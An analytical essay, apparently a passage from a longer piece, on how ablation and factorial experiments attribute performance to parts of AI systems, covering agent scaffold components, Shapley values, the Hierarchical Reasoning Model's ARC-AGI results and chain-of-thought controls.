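The original post recommended the think tool for long chains of tool calls and complicated policies, and extended thinking for simpler cases. After July 2025, Anthropic added a note that extended thinking had improved and that developers should use it instead of a separate think tool "in most cases". By this account, the tool had lost most of its value because extended thinking now did the same job better.

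For the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic dropped a "planning tool" that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used on SWE-bench, apparently the think tool under another name. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% without it, compared with 62.3% for the older model with it. On τ-bench, Anthropic evidently still thought a prompt about reasoning was worth including. It combined extended thinking with an addition to the prompt that encouraged the model to write down its thoughts as it worked. It also raised the limit on steps from 30 to 100, though most attempts finished in fewer than 30.

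None of this measures how much the tool's effect shrank. Measuring that takes another two-by-two design, in which the old and new models each run with and without the tool. The interaction between tool and model is the change in the tool's effect. Anthropic gave its advice without such a test. The airline results had shown no advantage for the tool over extended thinking to begin with, so the change in advice may partly correct an early overestimate.

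Tests of similar components on other models also give little support for a general benefit. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) made five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, call a think tool before every step of a customer service task, and found no consistent improvement. However, forcing a thought at every step differs from letting the model choose when to think. In *TextCraft* (2026), 18 models each played a text-based strategy game against themselves, with only one side given a private scratchpad of up to 2,000 characters. Both sides used the same level of built-in thinking, which for most models was the highest one tested. The side with the scratchpad won 61 games, lost 114 and drew 5. It came out ahead for only three models, winning seven of ten games with each, and with 18 models tested, those three results could easily be luck.

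Anthropic reports that parts of its scaffold for long coding sessions also became unnecessary with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it treated as the limit of its context, the text it can take in at once. The scaffold therefore cleared the context from time to time and passed written notes to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, so Anthropic removed the resets, and with Opus 4.6 it also stopped dividing the work into short sprints. The developer based these decisions on inspecting individual runs rather than on a benchmark. When the developer had tried cutting many parts at once, the results got worse and it was unclear which parts mattered, so the developer went back to removing one at a time.

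With Opus 4.5, the separate evaluator agent caught serious problems throughout a project. Opus 4.6 could do much of the same work reliably without it, but the evaluator was still useful on some tasks. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 build a music production program, for example, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

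## Five components tested in all thirty-two combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination, so it has no empty cell like the one in Anthropic's think-tool results. Engineers use it to find combinations they would miss by changing one thing at a time. In *Fractional Factorial Designs*, Rocke (2025) describes an experiment at SKF, a Swedish bearing maker, that tested a new heat treatment and a new ring shape. Bearings lasted 18 hours on average with neither change, 21 with only the heat treatment, 23 with only the new shape, and about 107 with both.

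Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, each a short block of text in the system prompt. The tool block defines commands to search for a topic, look up a keyword and submit the final answer. The planning block instructs the model to work out what information it still needs before each action, and the memory block instructs it to keep track of what it has found. The structured reasoning block sets a format for each step, from the evidence to the next action. The reflection block instructs the model to consider after each result whether it is closer to an answer.

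The main experiment used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The agent could take at most four steps per question. Liu ran each scaffold once, then repeated 16 of them on HotpotQA until each had ten runs, all with different random seeds. Liu also ran all 32 scaffolds once on HotpotQA with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

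| Active components | HotpotQA, 8B, ten seeds | GSM8K, 8B, one seed | HotpotQA, 70B, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.233 | 0.22 | 0.369 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.193 | 0.33 | 0.441 |
| Tool use, reflection, structured reasoning | 0.220 | 0.43 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.177 | 0.24 | 0.372 |

On HotpotQA, the small model scored 0.056 higher with tools alone than with all five components (95% interval 0.010 to 0.102), and tools alone scored higher in eight of the ten seeds. On GSM8K, the best scaffold had three components. Adding memory to those three left the score almost unchanged at 0.42, but adding planning as well cut it to 0.24.

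This pattern partly reversed with the larger model. In the single-seed runs, adding any one of the four other components to tool use lowered the 8B model's score but raised the 70B model's score by 0.022 to 0.072. Yet removing any one of the same four from the full 70B scaffold also raised the score, by 0.011 to 0.062. Perhaps the prompts help individually but interfere with each other when combined. But the eight 70B comparisons share just two starting scores, 0.369 and 0.372, and if both happened to be low in that run, the whole pattern could appear without any interaction between components.

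Liu ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, on only eight of the scaffolds, once each. It scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components, and Liu reports that every scaffold scored between 0.395 and 0.398. But the paper also reports that adding memory to one of them caused a 5% loss, which is too large to fit in that range. Liu suggests that more capable models are hurt less by unnecessary components. Another possible explanation is that the four-step limit or the word-overlap marking held all eight scores down to the same level, since Haiku scored below the 70B Llama's best.

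### An average over every order

The Shapley value condenses all 32 scores into one number per component. It comes from game theory, where, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a scaffold, the players are the components and a coalition is the set S that is already on. With n components, the value of component i is

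- φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins S. The first is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

In Liu's single-seed HotpotQA scores for the 8B model, for example, adding planning to the bare scaffold changes the score by −0.037. The average change is −0.058 with one other component already on, −0.032 with two, −0.017 with three and −0.003 with four. Planning's Shapley value is the plain average of these five numbers, −0.029, because in a random order planning is equally likely to be added first, second, third, fourth or fifth. The "main effect" that statisticians usually report from a factorial design instead gives equal weight to all 16 comparisons with and without planning,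 which gives −0.033.

| Component | Add-one-in effect | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Sum | +0.283 | +0.204 | +0.164 |

The full scaffold scored 0.163 more than the bare one. Apart from rounding, only the Shapley values add up to that gain, and they always do, because every order of adding the components starts with the bare scaffold and ends with the full one. Liu writes that tool use captures 70% of the scaffold's value, but this figure is tool use's Shapley value, 0.177, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all five. Tool use contributed more than the whole gain, and planning and memory offset part of its contribution.

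This average is useful for dividing credit among components, or for judging a component that will go into many scaffolds whose other parts aren't yet known. For a developer deciding whether to remove planning from the full scaffold, the leave-one-out effect is more relevant. On GSM8K, planning has a Shapley value of −0.057, but removing it from the full scaffold raised accuracy from 24% to 42%. For an agent that has only tools, the relevant measure is the change in score when a component is added to tool use alone. Adding structured reasoning this way lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.067 in the single-seed runs, although its Shapley value and leave-one-out effect are both positive.

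The Shapley value also averages over scaffolds that no one would use. Half the comparisons behind planning's −0.029 come from agents without tools, which averaged only 0.043. As Liu acknowledges, those agents also lack the command for submitting an answer, so part of the gain credited to "tool use" comes from being able to submit. On GSM8K the five Shapley values sum to the full scaffold's score, so the bare agent scored zero. A zero on school arithmetic probably reflects answers that the marking program couldn't find. Giving every scaffold the submission command would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of being able to submit.

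Treating tool use as a fixed part of the agent changes the ranking. The Shapley values over the 16 scaffolds with tools are +0.012 for structured reasoning, −0.007 for reflection, −0.035 for planning and −0.044 for memory, so memory replaces planning as the most harmful component. This new ranking depends heavily on one noisy comparison. Adding memory to tool use lowered the score by 0.104 in the single-seed runs, but by only 0.006 on average over ten seeds.

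Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, had earlier calculated Shapley values for agents with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A weak model, Llama 3 8B, ran all four by default, and the model under test replaced it in all 16 combinations of modules. Because every module stayed on, a module's value measures how much it benefits from a better model, not how much the agent gains from having the module.

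### Two prompts that hurt alone and help together

The most striking interaction in Liu's HotpotQA results involves structured reasoning and reflection. In the single-seed runs, tool use alone scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered this to 0.217 and adding reflection lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271, nearly the original score. With tools on throughout, the interaction is

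- (0.271 − 0.212) − (0.217 − 0.284) = +0.126

Structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.067 without reflection and raises it by 0.059 with it. One can imagine why, since a model that has to question its progress after every step may do so better with its evidence laid out in a fixed format. The averages over ten seeds, however, give a much smaller figure:

- (0.220 − 0.193) − (0.215 − 0.233) = +0.045

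Those ten seeds include the one that suggested the interaction in the first place. The other nine alone give about 0.036.

The first estimate could be so far off because a scaffold's score typically varied by 0.03 to 0.04 from seed to seed. If the four scores are treated as independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.07 with one seed and 0.02 with ten. The single-seed interaction was therefore less than two standard errors from zero, and the ten-seed interaction is about two. With the 70B model, the interaction is −0.022.

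The estimate is also likely to be too high because Liu singled out structured reasoning and reflection for the size of their interaction. Together with tool use, they had the largest interaction in the data, a three-way interaction of +0.175. This figure measures how much the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection changes when tools are added. It was −0.048 without tools and +0.126 with them, a difference of 0.174, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. Five components have 26 interactions: 10 between pairs, 10 among three, 5 among four and 1 among all five. The largest of 26 noisy estimates will usually be too large, because chance is likely to have inflated it. Liu calls the result exploratory, gives it a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and found almost no three-way interaction on GSM8K.

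The best scaffold's score also fell when it was tested on more seeds. Tool use alone came first in the single-seed runs with 0.284, but averaged about 0.227 over the nine other seeds. In the single-seed runs, the 16 scaffolds with tools had a standard deviation of 0.040, about as much as a single scaffold varies between seeds. If all 16 had been equally good, the results would have looked much the same, and the winner would have scored about 0.07 above the average by luck. The repeats make the comparison with the full scaffold credible, because tool use alone still beat all five components together when Liu left out the original seed (p = 0.046).

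### A good fit and many changes of sign

Liu also fitted a model that predicts each score by adding a fixed amount for each active component. It explains 91.6% of the variance among the 32 HotpotQA scores and predicts left-out scores better than a model that includes interactions between pairs. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. This conflicts with Liu's other conclusion, that no ranking of components is reliable in general, which is based on many cases where a component's effect changes sign depending on which others are active. For instance, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by about 0.07, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised it by 0.094.

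The 91.6% mostly reflects the difference between scaffolds with and without tools, which alone explains 86% of the variance. The other four components explain about two fifths of what remains, and the rest is interaction or noise. So the good fit is very weak evidence about whether planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection affect one another.

The evidence for widespread reversals isn't strong either. Liu compared each component's effect in a smaller scaffold with its effect in every larger scaffold that contains the smaller one, making 325 comparisons. The component did better in the larger scaffold in 183 of these, or 56%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 66%. Noise alone would produce about half. None of the 20 largest differences is significant after correction for the number of tests. Liu relies more on the ratio of the two effects, which would be 1 if they were equal and has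 a median of 0.52. But dividing one noisy number by another tends to give ratios below 1 even when the effects are equal. One run per scaffold is too little to distinguish a mostly additive pattern from one full of reversals.

The published scores contradict Liu's claim, also made as a warning, that adding components one at a time on GSM8K would stop at tool use alone and miss the best scaffold. Adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the highest score of all.

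A control for prompt length has a flaw too. Liu's scaffolds with two and four real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, while meaningless padding of the same length scored 0.031 and 0.024. The padded agents did no better than agents without tools, so they evidently had no search or submission commands, and the comparison again measures the value of the tools. A control for the other components would keep the tools and add padding. A test of prompt wording is more reassuring. Tool use alone beat all five components together by 3% to 20% in each of three paraphrases of the prompts, though the order of the other scaffolds changed a good deal.

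### Real tools on a stronger model

Most of this evidence comes from short prompts and an 8B model, far weaker than the models in current agents. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) ran a factorial experiment with three real tools and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their agent translates graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. One tool compiles the translation and returns any errors, another searches Lean's library for names and definitions, and a third asks a smaller specialised model for a draft. The instructions stayed the same, and only the list of available tools changed. The table shows the share of 400 translations that compiled and that two language models both judged faithful to the original.

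| Other tools | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 33.00% |
| Draft | 24.50% | 36.00% |
| Compiler | 61.25% | 62.00% |
| Compiler and draft | 58.75% | 60.50% |

Search added 12.4 points on average without the compiler and 1.2 with it. Its main effect of +6.8 points (95% interval 3.6 to 10.0) is well measured, but it doesn't match the effect on agents with the compiler or on those without it. The compiler's error messages provide much of the same information as search, such as whether a name exists. Search still cut the number of compiler calls by about 30% when the agent had no drafts. An average over combinations can hide this kind of overlap no matter how many tasks the experimenters run.

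So large effects and large interactions occur in stronger models too. Part of the jump from 19.75% to 61.25% with the compiler may come from having more attempts, because the version with no tools gave a single answer and couldn't revise it. Zhang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with all three tools, saw similar final scores, and concluded that the compiler's dominance doesn't depend on the model. But they didn't run these two models without the compiler, so the results can't show this.

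### Running half the combinations

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that the main effects remain measurable. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one for an agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids. They added four components to an existing coding agent:

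- retrieval, which searches the simulator's documentation by meaning;
- a stop check, which keeps the agent from finishing until its files pass a test of their structure;
- a validator, which runs the same test whenever the agent asks for it;
- memory, a short cheat sheet in the prompt.

Ho and colleagues tested four components in eight of the 16 possible combinations, those with none, two or all four of the components. Four of these scaffolds had retrieval and four did not. Each of the other components was on in two scaffolds of each group, so subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels their separate effects. On 17 tasks, with three runs each, the scaffolds with retrieval averaged 0.880 for similarity to a reference file, and those without it averaged 0.917. The difference of −0.037 is about four times its standard error for those tasks, judging by the variation between runs.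 The main effects of the other components were all within 0.011 of zero. In older runs on an overlapping set of tasks, retrieval had raised the scores of two weaker models by 0.175 and 0.115, so its effect too seems to depend on the model.

Running only half the combinations mixes each pair's interaction with another pair's. In these eight scaffolds, whenever retrieval and the stop check are both on or both off, the validator and memory are also both on or both off. The two pairs' interactions are therefore calculated in the same way, and the result is their sum. Ho and colleagues chose a factorial design partly because removing components one at a time would miss a case in which retrieval and the stop check help only together. The eight scaffolds could detect such a case, but couldn't distinguish it from one in which the validator and memory help only together. They also couldn't isolate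 the overlap between the stop check and the validator, which run the same test, because that interaction is mixed with the one between retrieval and memory.

Statisticians call this a Resolution IV design. As Rocke explains, each of its main effects is mixed with the interaction among the other three components, but not with interactions between pairs. Experimenters usually accept this because they expect interactions among three components to be small. A Resolution III design can fit more components into the same number of runs, but its main effects are mixed with interactions between pairs.

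Of Liu's 16 scaffolds with tools, eight have an even number of the other four components and eight have an odd number. The main effect of planning on the 8B model's HotpotQA score is −0.062 in the even half, −0.003 in the odd half and −0.032 across all 16. The gap between the halves could come from an interaction among memory, structured reasoning and reflection, but because the scores are noisy, it could also be chance. An experimenter who ran only one half would not have seen the gap.

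Large effects are much easier to detect. Ho and colleagues repeated the design with OpenFOAM, a fluid flow simulator, on 30 tasks with one run each. The four scaffolds with the stop check scored between 0.835 and 0.870, and the four without it scored between 0.681 and 0.697. The main effect of the stop check was +0.168, while the other main effects were within 0.007 of zero.

The evidence that the stop check raised the score is stronger than the evidence for Ho and colleagues' explanation. They credit the check with preventing missing files, but all eight scaffolds, including the four without it, produced every required file on every task. The score is 70% textual similarity to the reference files and 30% completeness, so the whole gain must come from similarity, which the check raised by about 0.24. Perhaps the check's tests of the files' structure made the agent revise their contents.

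For a third simulator, LAMMPS, which models the motion of atoms, Ho and colleagues ran only six scaffolds per model, and memory was on in all of them except the bare one, which had no added components. With DeepSeek's v4-flash model, they report memory as the most important component, worth 2.13 points out of 10. That figure is the average score of the five other scaffolds minus the score of the bare one, so it combines memory's effect with any effects of retrieval, the stop check and the validator. Running a scaffold with retrieval alone would have begun to separate them.

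## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: credit given to the wrong part

A much more widely discussed paper also credited one component with a gain that came mostly from other parts. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented HRM, a small puzzle-solving network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. They reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high. They credited a design that imitates the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published that August by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that an ordinary network in place of the two modules scored only a few points lower. Most of the gain came from a loop around the network.

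HRM is a trained architecture, not a language model agent. Its parts are trained together, so testing it without one of them usually means retraining it. But its outer loop works much like an agent's control loop. It feeds the network's last result back in for improvement, then stops or repeats, just as a coding agent revises a draft until a stopping rule is met. The main difference is that HRM passes a block of numbers between rounds, while an agent passes text. In either system, a higher score could come from the network or the loop.

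Some agents for these puzzles also rely on such a loop. In ARC Prize's 2025 results for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, the best refinement system was Poetiq's, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 54% at $30 per task, while the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20. This gap doesn't show how much the loop adds, because the two entries also differ in model and spending.

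### Four parts and one comparison

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, two or three pairs of grids demonstrate a rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. HRM's score on these tasks depends on at least four parts:

- Two modules, each a four-layer transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow one updates once using the result. This cycle runs twice per pass.
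- An outer loop of up to 16 passes, each starting from the state that the previous one left. In training, the network gets a correction after every pass, and a learned halting rule decides when to move on to another puzzle.
- Transformed copies. A program rotates, reflects and recolours each puzzle to make up to 1,000 versions. HRM solves them all, the program reverses the changes, and the two most common answers become the two attempts.
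- Puzzle identifiers. The network doesn't see the demonstration pairs when it solves a test grid. It gets only the grid and a learned code for the puzzle and its transformation, and has to learn in training which rule goes with which code.

The main evidence for the hierarchy was a comparison with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21.0%. But Wang and colleagues both replaced the transformer with the hierarchy and added the halting mechanism that governs the outer loop. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, complains that the HRM paper has no ablation table, which makes it hard to tell what each part contributes.

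Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the brain. In mice, activity in higher areas of the cortex varies in more independent ways than activity in lower, sensory areas. After training on Sudoku, HRM's slow module scored about three times as high as its fast one on a measure of this variety, while an untrained copy showed almost no difference between the two. This is evidence that training made the modules behave differently, but it doesn't show that the difference raised the score, and Wang and colleagues themselves call the evidence correlational.

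### A plain transformer in the hierarchy's place

ARC Prize first tested the whole system on 100 hidden tasks. HRM scored 32%, compared with the 41% that ARC Prize says the paper claimed on the 400 public tasks. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the 9-point drop could be chance. It could also reflect a difference in difficulty, since nobody had matched the two sets. ARC Prize estimates that a system overfitted to the public tasks could have fallen to 10% or less. HRM's performance was therefore largely real, but this test didn't show which part of the system produced it.

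Testing the two modules means replacing them, as with the executor in BenchHarness, because HRM can't produce an answer without a network. ARC Prize used an ordinary transformer with the same 27 million parameters and kept the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two networks did equally well with a single pass, and HRM was ahead with more passes, but the gap narrowed as the number of passes grew. The table uses Jolicoeur-Martineau's figures for these experiments, except for the transformer's single-pass score, which is inferred from ARC Prize's remark that the two were on par.

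| Network | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about 19% | 35.7% |
| Fast and slow modules | 19% | 39.0% |

The loop adds about 17 points to the transformer and 20 to HRM. The hierarchy adds roughly nothing without the loop and about 3 points with it, which is no larger than the standard error of the difference between two separate samples of 400 tasks. Wang and colleagues had apparently compared HRM with the loop to a transformer without it, since their baseline's 21.0% is close to what either network scores with one pass. This made the hierarchy appear to add about 19 points, but the loop can produce most of that gain with an ordinary transformer.

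ARC Prize matched the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. In one pass, HRM makes six module updates of four layers each, or 24 layers, while a transformer of the same size has eight. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* notes that networks that reuse their layers can be small and still need a lot of computation.

ARC Prize acknowledges that the extra computation may explain part of HRM's lead. To match HRM's compute, a baseline could run the transformer three times per pass. The extra computation and the transformer's lack of tuning both favour HRM, so correcting for them would probably shrink the hierarchy's effect further.

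Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, got a similar result on Sudoku. They removed the slow module and expanded the fast one to eight layers with a single update per pass, leaving the equivalent of a plain transformer inside the outer loop. This flat version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM.

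### Changing the dose

An experimenter can also keep a component and vary how much of it the system gets, as in a drug trial that compares doses. ARC Prize trained HRM with different limits on the number of passes. Going from one pass to two, which adds a single refinement, raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the one-pass score. The first refinement accounted for about two thirds of that gain. The learned halting rule mattered much less, since using a fixed 16 passes instead gave a score within a few points.

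ARC Prize also varied the number of updates the modules make, and the score fell with either more or fewer than the standard two. Two may be the best number for these puzzles, or the model's other settings may suit two updates better. On Sudoku, by contrast, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 55.0% and then 61.6% as the depth of a pass increased from 9 layers to 24 and then 48, after which it levelled off.

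ARC Prize then separated the loop's effect in training from its effect at test time. It trained one model with up to 16 passes, let it make 1, 4, 8 or 16 at test time, and compared it with models that had the same limit in training and testing. When tested with a single pass, which involves no refinement, the model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than the model trained with one. Further passes at test time added much less, so the loop helps mainly by improving how the network is trained.

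Training HRM without the loop lowers its score by about 20 points, whereas switching the loop off only at test time causes a small drop, which would suggest that the loop hardly matters. Retuning a scaffold's prompts and settings after removing a part can only shrink the drop, but retraining HRM without the loop makes the drop larger because the new network never gets the weights that the loop helped produce. The same difference could arise for a language model trained inside a particular scaffold. Removing a tool at test time would then measure what the tool does in use, but not what the model learned by training with it.

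A similar pattern appears in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor to HRM that Jolicoeur-Martineau built at Samsung. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) decoded one trained copy's answers after each repeated step. It solved 38.25% of the tasks after one step and 40.50% after four, and the score stayed the same after two more. Wang and colleagues had themselves reported that extra computation at test time helps HRM a lot on Sudoku but very little on ARC-AGI.

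### Training tasks, copies and identifiers

HRM learned from the demonstration pairs of 960 tasks: 400 training tasks, 160 tasks from a related benchmark, ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. The answers to the test grids stayed hidden, so this was not a leak. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, it still scored 31%, so the other 560 tasks add only about 10 points. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly learns the rule of each evaluation puzzle from that puzzle's own demonstrations, in effect storing a small program in its weights.

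The 31% may still partly reflect learning carried over from one evaluation task to another. To rule that out, ARC Prize would have had to train a separate model on each task, which it didn't have time to do. It guessed that the score would then be about 21%, the result of an earlier system that works this way.

HRM also scored nearly as well with 300 transformed copies as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within 4% of its maximum score. A model trained with many copies lost little when it voted over fewer, so the copies mattered more in training than in the vote.

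Roye-Azar and colleagues' test of TRM seems to contradict this. Voting over 1,000 copies raised accuracy by 10.75 points, from 29.25% to 40.00%. But they compared 1,000 votes with a single attempt at the original puzzle, whereas ARC Prize reduced the size of a larger pool. Both results could be right if the first few dozen votes bring most of the gain. The number of copies also matters for compute, because each extra copy requires another run of the network (*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, 2026).

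Roye-Azar and colleagues also replaced TRM's puzzle identifiers with a blank code or with the code of another puzzle. Accuracy fell from 40% to zero in both cases. The leave-one-out effect of the correct identifier is therefore the entire score, but removing the network would have the same effect. The identifier is the only thing that tells TRM which rule to apply, so removing it is like deleting the user's request from an agent's prompt. The result shows that this copy of TRM can't solve a puzzle without a code it has learned for that puzzle, but not that identifiers work better than other ways of conveying the rule.

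Testing that would require replacing the identifiers with something else, such as the demonstration pairs. HRM's designers told ARC Prize that they had made this comparison in earlier versions. They said demonstration pairs worked well on larger datasets of the same kind, but identifiers did significantly better on ARC, which has few examples. ARC Prize did not repeat the experiment. The designers' reply supports the use of identifiers but does not address the finding about the hierarchy.

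The identifiers also complicate the claim that HRM is small. According to Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, the count of 27 million parameters excludes the table of learned codes, which has another 449 million. TRM's count of 7 million excludes a table of almost the same size. TRM's network is a quarter the size of HRM's, but with the tables included, the two systems differ in size by only about 4%.

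### Which part of the hierarchy

Sapient Intelligence kept the design with a slow and a fast module in *HRM-Text-1B*, a language model with a billion parameters. Other researchers have largely stopped using it, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites the ablations as showing that the split into two modules is not the core factor in HRM's performance. That is a fair reading, but "hierarchy" covers several features that can be tested separately: two networks, two stored states and two rates of updating.

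Jolicoeur-Martineau tested how the number of networks and stored states affected TRM's score on Sudoku. TRM solved 87.4% of the puzzles with one shared network and 82.4% with two separate ones, so adding the second network lowered the score. Reducing the stored states from two to one lowered it to 71.9%. TRM also kept the two update rates, updating one state six times for every update of the other. Jolicoeur-Martineau describes the two states as a current answer and the working notes behind it, without reference to the brain.

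The flat version of HRM did well on Sudoku without a second state, which is hard to reconcile with the benefit of having one. Ge and Liao (2026) suggest an explanation in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* They describe a later network with a single state that matches TRM on Sudoku if every step also receives the state from the start of the pass, but does much worse without that connection. A second state may therefore help mainly by preserving earlier information, which a simpler connection can also do.

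Nobody has settled whether some other hierarchy would help on ARC-AGI-1. Neri and colleagues added an intermediate level to HRM, TRM and a third network without adding parameters, and found no consistent advantage. But they trained on a single graphics processor, and every version solved almost no puzzles.

To save memory and to resemble learning in the brain, Wang and colleagues corrected HRM's weights using only the last two of the six updates in each pass. They presented this shortcut as an advantage, but it may have lowered HRM's accuracy considerably. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put the shortcut into TRM, TRM's accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, close to HRM's 55.0%. The shortcut can't be blamed for all of HRM's lower score, though, because the seven drops in TRM's ablation table add up to 79 points, and TRM's whole lead over HRM is 32.

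## Reasoning templates and prompt formats: which part of the text does the work

Most of HRM's gain came from running its network repeatedly, not from the two modules its designers credited. Similarly, when a language model scores higher after writing out its reasoning, the gain may come from the extra computation used to write more text rather than from the reasoning itself.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer. The model follows the pattern and writes reasoning of its own before it answers a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with eight examples. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM solved 17.9% with plain question-and-answer examples and 56.9% with reasoning in them. At least four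 things could produce such a gain:

- computation: a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so extra text before the answer lets it calculate more;
- content: the reasoning records intermediate results, which the model can use in later steps;
- layout: the examples show the model what sort of text to write, without teaching it how to solve anything;
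- extraction: a fixed phrase such as "The answer is 11" makes the answer easier to find.

### Equations, dots and reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues wrote three other sets of examples to test some of these explanations. The first replaced the reasoning with an equation, the second replaced it with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation, and the third put the reasoning after the answer. The table gives the results for LaMDA, another Google model, on GSM8K and two sets of easier problems.

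| What the model wrote before its answer | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Nothing, with reasoning after the answer | 6.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Dots | 6.4% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| An equation | 5.4% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Full reasoning | 14.3% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

When the reasoning came after the answer, the prompt contained much the same words as the full version, but the model had to answer first, and it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. This rules out the idea that the examples help by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, since they could do that in either order. It also rules out any benefit from a longer prompt as such.

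The equations produced 5.8 points of the 6.5-point gain on ASDiv, 6.9 of the 14.7 on MAWPS, and nothing on GSM8K. So the content of the text matters, and harder problems need more than an equation. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are too complicated for the model to turn into an equation in one step.

The dots test whether extra computation helps when the added text has no content. They gave no gain on any of these sets, and the researchers concluded that extra computation by itself doesn't explain the method's success. But a sum such as 5 + 6 = 11 has ten characters, so the model wrote only about ten dots in place of two or three sentences. The dots are a fair control for the equations, which are the same length and scored 6.5 points higher on ASDiv and 8.8 higher on MAWPS, but they are too short to be a fair control for the full reasoning.

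### Wrong reasoning in the examples

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) kept the layout of the examples but made the reasoning wrong. One example asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. Valid reasoning adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35. The invalid version calculates that one sister has 10 more than the other, adds 35, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39. Other versions jumbled the order of the steps or described a different problem with different numbers.

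The table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions for two OpenAI models and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google trained on written-out solutions.

| Reasoning in the examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Valid | 48.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Invalid | 39.5% | 51.5% | 64.4% |
| Jumbled | 23.1% | 31.0% | 64.2% |
| About a different problem | 11.0% | 16.2% | 64.5% |

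Wang and colleagues report that models keep over 80% of their performance when the reasoning in the prompt's examples is invalid. Text-davinci-002 scored 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning, or 81% of the original score. But it scored 15.4% with no reasoning in the examples, so the invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain.

The researchers' own counts contradict their further claim of a "low chance for any systematic difference" between valid and invalid examples. The model solved 134 of the 800 questions only with the valid examples and 62 only with the invalid ones. This gap of 9.0 points has a standard error of about 1.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gap might still come from wording, since the experiment used only one invalid version.

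These findings concern the reasoning in the prompt, not the reasoning the model writes. When text-davinci-002 answered correctly after invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always valid. So the model can't have learned most of its method from the examples, but it may well need to reason validly itself to answer correctly. After examples about a different problem, 15 of the 20 outputs that the researchers read were irrelevant to the question, and some were about topics such as cats and dogs.

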